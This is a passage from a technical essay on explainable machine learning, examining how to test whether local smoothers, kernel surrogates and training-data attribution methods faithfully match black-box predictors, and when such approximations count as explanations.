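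More recently, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 queries, once by influence and once by BM25, a search-engine score based on shared words. For the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11 per cent of their documents on average. Unrelated rankings would share 0.1 per cent, so the overlap is far above chance, but most of the influential documents were not among the closest in wording. Agreement ranged from almost complete for some queries to none for others. It also depended on how they estimated influence, falling to 1 per cent with a method that takes less compute and uses only gradients.

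Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training texts on seven fine-tuned models. They tested how often one method's scores correctly predicted which of two texts another method ranked higher, which guessing would do half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for methods of the same type, such as two based on gradients. For methods of different types, it exceeded 65 per cent only when one used shared words and the other used text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). A text that is near by one measure may therefore be far by another, so a claim that influential texts are "similar" is unclear unless the measure is specified.

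In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the top-ranked texts and retrained to test whether those texts mattered, which rankings alone cannot show. For each of 15 grammatical rules, they set aside sentences that directly contained the construction and found the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the training data. Removing these 60,000 reduced accuracy on the rule by a median of 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also reduced accuracy more than removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most words with the test sentences.

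The influential sentences resembled the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. Their word-overlap scores were only 1.15 to 1.33 times those of the random group. For the 11 rules where Dai and colleagues could compare grammatical structure, the influential sentences met the relevant conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. For example, one test measures whether a model prefers "this sketch" to "this sketches", and an influential sentence for that rule contains "those products". The model had only 67 million parameters, so structural similarity is not confined to large models.

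The result is different for facts. *Under the Influence* checked the ten most influential sentences for facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, such as the capital of France. Only 19 per cent named both the country and the city, and 66 per cent named just one of them. A sentence that mentions only Paris resembles the query in wording but doesn't state the fact. This pattern is partly due to the method, which rescales gradients in a way that favours very short texts containing a single name.

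Reasoning seems to draw on a broader kind of similarity. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question often had a similar influence on its answers to others of the same type, and many of these documents used formulas or code to show how to solve such questions. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from question to question.

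Measuring distance in a model's learned features does not separate meaning from wording either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model's internal representations, a sentence can be closer to one with the same words but a different meaning than to its own paraphrase. This happened in models with and without instruction tuning.

Weights are local only if most of the weight falls on cases similar to the query. Most of the evidence on what influential texts have in common with a query covers only the texts ranked most influential. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many texts, so the top ten or hundred could all resemble the query while most of the total influence came from texts that do not.

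## Testing whether a local smoother matches the predictor

A smoother can match a black box in several ways, some much easier than others. Two models can be equally accurate and still give different predictions, or give the same predictions for different reasons.

### Four kinds of match

Equal average accuracy is the weakest kind of match between a smoother and a predictor. Suppose four deliveries each took 20 minutes. One model predicts 18, 22, 18 and 22 minutes, and another predicts 22, 18, 22 and 18. Both have a mean squared error of 4, but their predictions differ by 4 minutes on every delivery.

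Accuracy limits how much two predictors can disagree. If their root-mean-square errors are $a$ and $b$, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions lies between $|a-b|$ and $a+b$. Here both errors are 2, so the difference can be anywhere from 0 to 4. Two nearly perfect predictors must nearly agree, but when the outcomes are noisy, neither error can be small, so the bound allows large differences.

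Matching predictions is a stricter standard, because the two models must give similar outputs at the same inputs. Their slopes can still differ. Suppose the courier's app rounds the time $7 + 3x$ to the nearest minute. Its output is always within half a minute of the unrounded line, but the line has a slope of 3, while the app's output has a slope of zero except where it jumps. If two models agreed exactly at every input, their slopes would agree too, but surrogates agree only approximately.

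The strictest standard requires the smoother and the predictor to give the same weights to the same outcomes at every query. If they do, their predictions and slopes must match as well. Predictions and slopes can also match when the weights differ, as they did for least squares and local linear regression on the courier's original deliveries. A forest-guided smoother cannot meet this standard, because the forest weights one half of the data and the smoother weights the other. At most, it can put its weight in the same regions of the input space as the forest.

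### The accuracy test in forest-guided smoothing

Verdinelli and Wasserman measure how much accuracy someone loses by using the smoother $\hat\mu$ in place of the forest $\hat\mu_{RF}$:

$$\Gamma = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - \hat\mu(X))^2 - (Y - \hat\mu_{RF}(X))^2\bigr].$$

A positive $\Gamma$ means the smoother predicts worse. For the five-input simulation with two S-shaped curves, the paper reports a 95 per cent interval of −0.134 ± 4.9 and concludes that the smoother appears to approximate the forest well.

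The interval is too wide to support that conclusion. It runs from about −5.0 to 4.8, in a simulation where the noise has a variance of 25. The true function has a variance of about 18.9 across the inputs, and $x_2$ contributes 3.8 of that. If the forest were perfect, a smoother that got $x_1$ exactly right and ignored $x_2$ would have a $\Gamma$ of 3.8, which is inside the interval.

An interval that contains zero shows only that the test did not detect a difference. To establish equivalence, the researcher must choose the largest acceptable $\Gamma$ in advance and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. For a limit of 1, the interval would have to be at least five times narrower, which requires at least 24 times as many test cases. Even that would establish only equal accuracy, which the two delivery predictors also have, since their $\Gamma$ is exactly zero.

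The printed estimator also reverses the sign of the definition, because it subtracts the smoother's average squared error from the forest's. A value of −0.134 therefore means that the smoother was slightly less accurate than the forest, rather than slightly more accurate as it would under the definition. This fits Verdinelli and Wasserman's remark that they saw a very slight loss. The sign does not affect the width.

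Their procedure splits the data into four groups. It trains the forest on one group, builds the smoother from another, and tests each model on one of the remaining two. The two models therefore learn from different cases. Even two forests grown by the same algorithm would disagree at many points if they were trained on different samples, so the test compares two methods, not a particular forest with its own surrogate.

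If two predictors are almost identical, the difference between their errors on shared test cases hardly varies, and the usual normal approximation can fail. Separate test cases avoid this problem, but the noise no longer cancels. With 125 cases in each test group, noise alone would give a confidence interval with a half-width of about 8.8, so the reported 4.9 probably either comes from a larger sample or is a single standard error. On 125 shared cases, with predictions that typically differ by 1, noise would contribute only about 1.8 to the half-width.

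Verdinelli and Wasserman provide better evidence of a match. They plot the forest's predictions against the smoother's at the same inputs, do the same for the absolute residuals, and find the two fits very similar. But the fits would be somewhat similar even if the smoother were not a faithful surrogate, because both models follow the same true function. If their errors were unrelated and each had a variance of 3, their predictions would still have a correlation of 0.86. Their residuals would have a correlation of 0.89, because both sets contain the same noise. A faithful surrogate must also reproduce the forest's errors. In a simulation, where the researcher knows the true function, plotting one model's errors against the other's would show whether it does.

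### Kernel surrogates for neural networks

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested for a closer match. They measured the similarity of inputs to trained classifiers with a version of the tangent kernel, computed at the final parameters, summed over the classes and rescaled so that identical inputs score 1. Their surrogate was a linear classifier that predicted each input's class from its similarity scores with all the training cases. They trained it on the original labels, not on the network's outputs.

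They rejected test accuracy as a measure of fidelity because two models can have the same accuracy while getting different cases right. Their main measure is Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, computed from the probabilities each model assigns to the correct class of every test case. For each pair of cases, they check whether both models give the higher probability to the same case. Apart from ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs the models order alike minus the share they order differently. A perfect score does not require equal probabilities. For example, if the network gives two cases 0.9 and 0.8 and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the order is the same.

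They also report a shared-error rate, which measures how often the two models assign the same cases to the same wrong class. This addresses the problem with Verdinelli and Wasserman's scatterplots, since two models can agree on the easy cases without making the same mistakes.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the surrogate for ResNet18, an image classifier, was about 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the network, which scored 93.1 per cent. The rank correlation was 0.776, so the two models ordered about 89 per cent of pairs the same way, and the shared-error rate was 0.75. For BERT-base, a language model that judged whether sentences in the CoLA collection were acceptable English, the surrogate was 0.1 percentage points less accurate and the rank correlation was 0.78, averaged over four models. In the table's separate comparison of kernels, BERT's score with the same kernel was slightly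 higher.

| Source of the similarity scores | ResNet18: accuracy gap | ResNet18: τ | ResNet18: shared errors | BERT: accuracy gap | BERT: τ | BERT: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of each class output | −0.30 | 0.78 | 0.75 | +0.1 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Gradients of the summed outputs, randomly compressed | −0.30 | 0.41 | 0.71 | +0.5 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Features from several layers | −0.32 | 0.77 | 0.80 | −0.3 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
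| Features from the last layer | −0.20 | 0.63 | 0.73 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The first two kernels have the same accuracy gap on ResNet18, but their rank correlations are 0.78 and 0.41. This is strong evidence that accuracy can't be used to measure fidelity. The two fidelity measures also give conflicting results on BERT, where the last-layer kernel has the highest shared-error rate in the table and the lowest rank correlation. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to choose the best kernel.

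A rank correlation of 0.78 is also hard to interpret, because any two good classifiers tend to have high confidence on easy cases and low confidence on hard ones. The rank correlation between two separately trained copies of the network would be a useful baseline.

The match got worse when Engel and colleagues trained a network on deliberately corrupted data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and relabelled them as one target class. For the kernel based on each class output, the rank correlation fell from 0.64 on clean test images to 0.57 on images with the square, and the shared-error rate fell from 0.44 to 0.12. With last-layer features, the surrogate's accuracy on images with the square was 81 points below the network's. They also found that a related kernel surrogate failed to reproduce a network's behaviour under adversarial attack, where someone alters inputs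 to cause mistakes. A surrogate that matches the network on ordinary inputs may therefore fail to match it on the unusual ones that an auditor cares about most.

Computing the most faithful kernel took 389 hours for ResNet18 on one processor. Randomly compressing the gradients reduced this to just over an hour and lowered the rank correlation only from 0.776 to 0.737.

### Later tests

More recent work still uses average error as evidence that a kernel represents a network. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) compares a network that predicts critical temperatures with a regression that uses the network's tangent kernel. The network's error was 2.11 kelvins and the regression's was 2.24. With the kernel from before training, the regression's error was 21.7. The paper concludes that the trained kernel encodes a substantial part of what the network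 learned. The drop from 21.7 to 2.24 shows that training made the kernel far more useful. But the network's and the regression's predictions could still differ from each other by as much as either error, or more.

Accuracy is more useful for rejecting a match than for confirming one. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested a theorem that equates trained networks with regression on their tangent kernels. When they added a layer to a network and updated the kernel to match, the network's error and the regression's error did not change in the same way. Regression with a kernel that does not depend on training had almost the same error as regression with the tangent kernel. They concluded that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

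Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, directly measured the distance between a fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linearised version. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, with a penalty for moving away from its starting parameters. The linearised version, taken at those starting parameters, is equivalent to a tangent-kernel regression. On a sentiment task, reducing the penalty from 10 to 0.1 increased the distance from 2.30 to 3.40, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed between 91 and 93 per cent. With no penalty, however, the distance was only 2.79.

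*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest models in these tests. It compares eleven language models, including open ones with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and closed ones such as GPT-4o. The surrogates are other language models, not smoothers, but the tests separate agreement on predictions from agreement on what drives them. The researchers recorded the log-odds of each model's answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage. They then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change in log-odds, which is comparable to a slope.

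For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for log-odds, 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of removing single words. Much of the agreement on predictions came from both models predicting the right answer. Among questions whose true answer was yes, the squared correlation was 0.50 for log-odds and 0.43 for sentence effects, and among those whose answer was no, it was 0.41 and 0.43. When the questions were further restricted to those both models answered correctly, agreement was higher on sentence effects than on log-odds. Agreement on predictions is therefore a poor guide to agreement on reasons, and can overstate or understate it.

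Averages can also hide differences between queries. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open-model surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the same sentence was most influential for both models 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance. On the other questions, this happened only 47 per cent of the time.

Tests of training-case weights usually involve retraining. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how a model's outputs change when training omits a random part of the data. Its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the true outputs when 1 per cent of the data was missing, and less well at 20 per cent. The paper attributes this decline to curvature, which makes a weighted sum less accurate for larger changes to the training set. The comparison methods often had correlations below 0.4. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate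 Models for Task Attribution* (2026) applies kernel surrogates to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and evaluates them against the effects of leaving out whole training tasks. None of these tests compares a local smoother's weights with those of a large network.

### Why a smoother may fail to match

Verdinelli and Wasserman found little difference between the forest and the smoother in their examples, but note that they did not consider complex problems with many inputs. They say it is challenging to determine when a local smoother can approximate a complex predictor.

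A local smoother may fail to match the predictor partly because a bandwidth matrix describes an ellipse, while the predictor's weights can have other shapes. Suppose half the trees in a forest put the query (0, 0) in a leaf that extends 1 unit either way along $x_1$ and 0.1 units either way along $x_2$, and the other half put it in a leaf with these dimensions swapped. If the cases are evenly spread within each leaf, the weights form a cross, but the bandwidth formula gives a circle with a bandwidth of about 0.41. A case at (0.4, 0.4) then gets 2.6 times as much weight from the Gaussian kernel as a case at (0.8, 0), although the forest gives weight only to the case at (0.8, 0).

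The match is worse when the weights have several peaks. Suppose a network has learned a daily cycle and, for a query at noon, puts equal weight on noon that day, the day before and the day after. The formula gives a bandwidth of 19.6 hours. A case at midnight then scores 0.83 and a case at noon the next day scores 0.47, although the network gives midnight no weight. Reducing the resolution $h$ would exclude noon on the other two days before it excluded midnight.

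The matrix $H_x$ has no inverse when there are more inputs than training cases with positive weight. With 100 inputs and 30 such cases, for example, its bandwidth is exactly zero in at least 70 directions. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible, but then the constant, rather than the forest, sets the bandwidth in those directions. The local plane also has too many coefficients, and the penalty that Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest for them would shrink the slopes, as it does in local linear forests.

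Sparse data also force a smoother to use distant cases when there are many inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a cube-shaped neighbourhood that holds 1 per cent of the data covers 63 per cent of each input's range when there are 10 inputs, and more than 95 per cent when there are 100. Such a smoother is no longer local, and it will miss curvature unless most of the inputs are irrelevant. For highly variable functions such as parity, even the nearest cases can be misleading.

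The theorem for forest-guided smoothing gives little assurance that the smoother matches the forest. It compares the smoother with the true function instead, and it assumes that this function is smooth, which nobody can verify from a finite sample because a narrow spike could lie between the data points. Fidelity is easier to check than accuracy in one respect, because checking it does not require collecting outcomes. Anyone with unrestricted access to the black box can compare its predictions with the smoother's at as many inputs as they like.

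### How many queries an audit needs

Many people who receive explanations do not have that access. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, each with a classifier's decision and an explanation. Job applicants who pool their results would be in this position.

In this framework, an explanation at $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that should agree with the black box there. The local loss is the share of cases in $R_x$ on which the two disagree. The auditor sets a threshold $\gamma$ and tries to estimate how often the local loss reaches it. How hard this is depends on the locality $\lambda$, the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region.

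They proved that for any auditor and almost any distribution of inputs, some classifier and set of explanations will defeat the auditor with probability at least one third if the number of cases satisfies

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\varepsilon}} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, $\gamma$ to be below 1/3, and $\lambda$ to be small compared with the tolerances. The number of cases needed therefore grows roughly like $1/\lambda$. A second theorem gives an auditing method that works with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, for fixed tolerances and apart from logarithmic factors. The number grows this way because the auditor needs other cases in an explanation's region to check it, and if the region contains one person in a million,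 it takes about a million people to find one.

Regions can easily be that small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data points lie on three concentric spheres and the middle sphere forms one class. A linear explanation at a point on the outer sphere, valid within a ball around that point, either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of input variables. This upper limit on coverage is about one data point in 20,000 for $d = 10$ and less than one in a billion for $d = 20$.

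The lower bound is a worst case and applies only to auditors with restricted access. An auditor who can query the black box at chosen inputs can sample inside $R_x$ and estimate the local loss to within 5 percentage points with about 385 queries, however many inputs there are. The remaining problem is making the artificial inputs resemble real cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing such an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the classifier and still mislead.

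### When a simple model can match at all

Failing to find a good surrogate does not show that none exists. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) directly studies whether one exists. It approximates a yes-or-no classifier over the whole input space by a decision tree whose questions come from a fixed family, and measures simplicity by the tree's depth.

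They call a classifier approximable if, for every distribution of inputs and every error $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite tree disagrees with it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. It is interpretable if, in addition, a function of $\varepsilon$ alone limits the necessary depth under every distribution, at least once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Their main theorem covers families of questions with limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension) and leaves exactly three possibilities:

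- The classifier is not approximable.
- It is approximable but not interpretable.
- A single depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

A disc in the plane illustrates all three. A tree that can split only on vertical lines cannot approximate the disc, because it cannot distinguish points above the disc from points inside it. A tree that can split on lines at any angle can approximate the disc as closely as we like, but the depth it needs grows without limit as the data concentrate around the edge. If no data fall in a narrow ring just outside the disc, one polygon separates the classes perfectly. For a disc of radius 1, eight sides are enough for a ring 0.1 wide, and 23 for a ring 0.01 wide.

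Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two possibilities. If any limit on depth holds for all distributions, even one that grows by a level each time the allowed error is halved, then a constant limit does too. The proof has two cases. If trees of some fixed depth can beat guessing by a fixed margin under every distribution, a majority vote over a fixed number of these trees is right on any finite set of inputs, and a single deeper tree can compute that vote. A sampling argument extends the result to whole distributions. If no fixed depth is enough, Bressan and colleagues combine the distributions that require ever deeper trees into a single distribution for which the required depth exceeds any proposed limit.

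The theorem does not apply directly to local smoothers, and it gives no method for finding the tree. It is more useful as a warning about claims that cover "every distribution", because a surrogate that is simple and accurate on today's inputs may have to become far more complex to stay accurate when the inputs move towards a decision boundary. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, see this theorem as support for the view that useful local explanations exist everywhere only for simple functions.

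### A sequence of checks

Anyone using a local smoother as a surrogate can test in stages whether it matches the predictor, and stop at the level their claim requires.

1. Choose the inputs, the distance and the largest acceptable disagreement before looking at the results. For delivery times, this might be 2 minutes on real routes within 1 km of the query. Keep the black box fixed, and build the smoother from that same black box.

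2. Compare accuracy on the same held-out cases. A large gap rules out a close match. A small gap proves little, so continue.

3. Compare predictions at new inputs and report the typical and the largest difference. If 300 random inputs show no unacceptable disagreement, the true rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Check separately whether the smoother reproduces the black box's mistakes, and compare its score with that of a crude surrogate, such as a single linear model. This stage is enough for someone who only wants to replace the black box's predictions with cheaper ones.

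4. To interpret slopes, change one input at a time by a realistic amount and compare how the two predictions move. A forest needs a finite change because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Use several sizes of change, since Plumb and colleagues found that the ranking of MAPLE and LIME depended on the distance. Change pairs of inputs together as well, or the test will miss interactions.

5. To interpret bandwidths or lists of cases, compare the weights. When both sets of weights are on the same cases, half the sum of the absolute differences is a convenient measure. In the four-case forest at the query 2.2, the forest's weights are 0.42, 0.42, 0.17 and 0, while the forest-guided smoother's are 0.19, 0.47, 0.30 and 0.05. The measure is 0.23, and the predictions are 3.50 and 4.59, so this smoother fails as a surrogate at that query. If the weights are on different cases, compare how much weight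 each model puts in the same regions. If the claim is about the effect of removing cases, retrain without them.

6. Repeat the relevant checks where data are sparse, near jumps or decision boundaries, and on any unusual inputs that the black box will meet in use. Report these results separately, because a good average can hide a complete failure in one of these groups.

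## When a good approximation is also an explanation

Suppose a local smoother's predictions pass every check against a black box. Someone who then reads the smoother to learn about the black box relies on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Near the query point, the smoother's predictions match the black box's.
2. A person can read the smoother, for example by looking at its local slopes.
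3. Therefore, what the person reads from the smoother is also true of the black box.

Verdinelli and Wasserman assert the second premise when they call their smoother very interpretable because it is simple and linear. They are more careful about the conclusion, since they do not try to explain why the forest predicts well. But they also use the smoother to explore the forest's structure, which works only if the conclusion holds for at least some of what a reader sees in the smoother.

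### Matching predictions and matching slopes

A match in predictions over a range limits only how far the average slopes over that range can differ. Suppose that, as one input varies within a distance $r$ of the query, the predictions of a line and a black box differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Their changes from one end of this range to the other then differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The ends are $2r$ apart, so the line's slope is within $\varepsilon/r$ of the black box's average slope over the range.

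If a line with a slope of 3 minutes per kilometre matches a courier app's predicted times to within half a minute for 1 km either way, the app's average slope over that range is between 2.5 and 3.5. If the match holds for only 0.1 km either way, the average slope could be anywhere from −2 to 8.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the reader and the number of inputs. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defines a model as interpretable for a person if that person can understand it well enough. At each query, a forest-guided smoother with five inputs has five slopes and a bandwidth matrix with 15 separate entries. With 70 inputs, it has 70 slopes and 2,485 entries.

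Even a single slope is easy to misread. In the four-case example, the forest-guided smoother has a slope of 2.57 at the query 2.2. Moving the query from 2.1 to 2.3 raises the smoother's prediction from 4.31 to 4.89, or 2.9 per unit. The two numbers differ because the slope describes one fitted line, while the bandwidth changes with the query. The forest's own prediction doesn't change between those inputs.

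### Outputs, mechanism and world

Whether a good approximation is also an explanation depends on the claim being made. A close enough match over a wide enough range supports a claim about the app's outputs, such as "the predicted time rises by about 3 minutes per kilometre here". It isn't enough to establish a claim about mechanism, such as "the app uses distance". When parcel weight is always proportional to distance, as in the earlier courier example, a surrogate that uses only weight can match an app that uses only distance on every recorded delivery. A claim about the world, such as "longer routes take longer", also requires the app's predictions to be right.

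Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes how a surrogate simplifies a black box from how the black box simplifies the world. Forest-guided smoothing mixes the two, because its bandwidths come from the forest but its slopes from observed outcomes. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that such methods can still contribute to science by suggesting hypotheses about the world, which researchers must then test empirically.

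### Explanations that rule something out

In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation narrows down what a predictor could be. They start from a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that are possible given what the reader already knows, such as all decision trees of depth three. For a predictor $f$, a query $x_0$ and an explanation $E$, they define two smaller sets:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}.$$

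$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains every function that gives the same prediction at the query, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is the subset that would also receive the same explanation. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. It is informative if $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ has a strictly lower Rademacher complexity than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. Draw $n$ random inputs, label each $+1$ or $-1$ by a coin flip, and find the function in the set whose outputs best agree with the labels:

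$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the label of $x_i$. If the set can fit any labels, knowing that the predictor belongs to it says little about the predictor's outputs elsewhere.

Suppose the reader knows that the predictor is a line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1, and that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A coin flip labels one random input $x$ as 1 or −1, and a line's score is the label times its output at $x$. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 or −1 and scores $|x|$, which averages 0.5. If an explanation reveals that the slope is 0.3, only one line is left, and its average score is zero because the label is random. The explanation is informative because it lowers the average best score from 0.5 to zero.

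Tiny wiggles are enough to destroy this information. The functions $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ and $x - 0.01\sin(1000x)$ both stay within 0.01 of the line $x$, but their slopes at zero are 11 and −9. In general, if the function class allows such wiggles, we can take the function that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny neighbourhood of the query until it has the reported gradient, without changing its values at the sampled inputs. The complexity therefore stays the same.

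The table lists the main results, all under technical conditions on the data distribution.

| What the reader knows about the predictor | What the explanation reports | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Gradient | Yes |
| Differentiable and close to such a linear function | Gradient | No |
| Differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1 | Gradient | No |
| Polynomial of any degree, with outputs between −1 and 1 | Gradient | No |
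| Polynomial of limited degree, with bounded coefficients | Gradient | Yes |
| Bounded gradient that changes at a limited rate | Gradient | Yes |
| Bounded gradient | Gradient, plus a region where it changes at a limited rate | Yes |
| Decision tree of depth three | Gradient | No |
| Decision tree of any depth | SHAP values | No |
| Decision tree of limited depth | SHAP values | Yes, for large enough n |
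| Decision tree of any depth | Rule with some exceptions | No |
| Decision tree of any depth | Rule without exceptions | Yes |

Suppose the slope can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. Then at a distance $r$ from the query, the function lies within $\beta r^2/2$ of the tangent line at the query. A bound on the gradient alone would not guarantee this, because the slope could still change abruptly right next to the query. If the slope at the query is 3 minutes per kilometre and $\beta$ is 2, moving half a kilometre changes the prediction by 1.5 minutes, give or take 0.25. The limit $\beta$ can come from what the reader already knows, or the explanation can state it along with the radius within which it holds.

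One weakness of the definition is that any strict reduction in complexity counts as informative, however small, so a region of stability far too small to be useful would qualify. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

A reader can learn something tangible from an explanation that is uninformative by this definition, although Günther and colleagues conclude otherwise. Consider a rule that gives the predictor's label correctly for 99 per cent of the cases it covers. For trees of unlimited depth, the rule is uninformative because, whichever inputs we sample, some tree could have its exceptions at exactly those inputs. But a reader who applies the rule to a randomly chosen case it covers still has a 99 per cent chance of getting the label right. Their argument is more convincing for a gradient at a single point, which comes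 with no such percentage.

Real forests also have limited depth. A tree trained on 1,000 cases has at most 1,000 leaves, and a reader who knows this can rule out some functions that the unlimited-depth results allow.

### What to report with a local slope

Günther and colleagues show that, for a tree of depth three, a zero gradient rules out only trees with a boundary exactly at the query. The same reasoning suggests that a forest's gradient, which is also zero almost everywhere, is uninformative. By contrast, a slope fitted to the forest's outputs over a region depends on how the forest behaves across that region.

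The theorems do not cover fitted slopes, but they suggest that a slope should be reported with its region, resolution and error of fit. The two-tree forest, whose output jumps from 3.5 to 6.5 at an input of 2.5, illustrates why. The table shows the earlier lines fitted to the forest's outputs around the query 2.2, now with their errors of fit.

| Region | Slope of the line | Forest's average rise per unit | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
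|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7 to 2.7 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 1.54 |
| 1.2 to 3.2 | 2.05 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.66 |

The slopes 0, 2.88 and 2.05 are all correct fits, so a reader cannot tell which one is right without knowing the region. The reader also needs to know the error. In the middle row, the line gets the total rise almost right, but its largest error is about half of that rise, which suggests that the forest may jump rather than climb steadily.

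If the typical error is small, the line is close to the forest for most inputs in the region. For trees of unlimited depth, this would not be informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, for the same reason that a rule with exceptions is not. A small enough limit on the largest error would be informative, because it restricts the forest's output at every input in the region.

Sampling can estimate the typical error but can miss the largest. Anyone who has the trees can avoid this problem by finding the smallest and largest predictions among the leaves in each tree that overlap the region, then averaging each over the trees. The forest's output must lie between the two averages. For the region from 1.7 to 2.7, these limits are 3.5 and 6.5, which are exact here. With many trees the limits may be loose, but dividing the region into smaller boxes tightens them.

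To explain a forest's predictions, forest-guided smoothing needs a stated region and a measure of how well the smoother describes the forest there. Its Gaussian kernel gives every point some weight, so the analyst should choose a region, such as all points within one bandwidth of the query, and report it in the original units along with $h$. The smoother is fitted to observed outcomes, so its residuals do not measure how well it describes the forest. Measuring that requires comparing the smoother's line with the forest's predictions across the region.

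*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of advice into a document for users. One of its cards explains a loan refusal by a decision tree trained on German credit data. The tree would approve the applicant if they opened a savings account and saved 100 marks. The card adds that the advice holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. It also warns that other changes, such as a new job, may alter the decision. Without these additions, an applicant might assume that the advice will still apply after two years of saving.

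The second card helps a doctor interpret SHAP values for heart disease. A plot of the SHAP values for age may rise with age even when the model's prediction for a particular patient falls, because changing the patient's age also changes the SHAP values of other inputs. The card takes the 50 most similar patients, varies each one's age while keeping everything else fixed, and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the gap is wide, the doctor should not use the SHAP plot to predict the effect of age.

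The same check would suit local slopes with several inputs. An analyst could change one input for every real case in the region and report the range of resulting changes in the prediction next to the slope. In a product such as $x_1x_2$, the range would show that the effect of one input depends on the other, which a single slope cannot show. The range covers only the cases tested, so changes elsewhere in the region could fall outside it.

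It is less certain whether people understand such reports better. The paper cites an experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues (2024), in which people found advice that covers a region easier to understand, but it leaves tests of the cards themselves to future work. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that earlier experiments with interpretable models and surrogates sometimes gave counterintuitive results, so a mathematically sound card could still mislead its readers.

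### The objection that surrogates must be wrong

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If the surrogate matches 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader who doesn't know which ones cannot trust any of them.

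Rudin is more concerned that a surrogate may match a model's predictions while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. The linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

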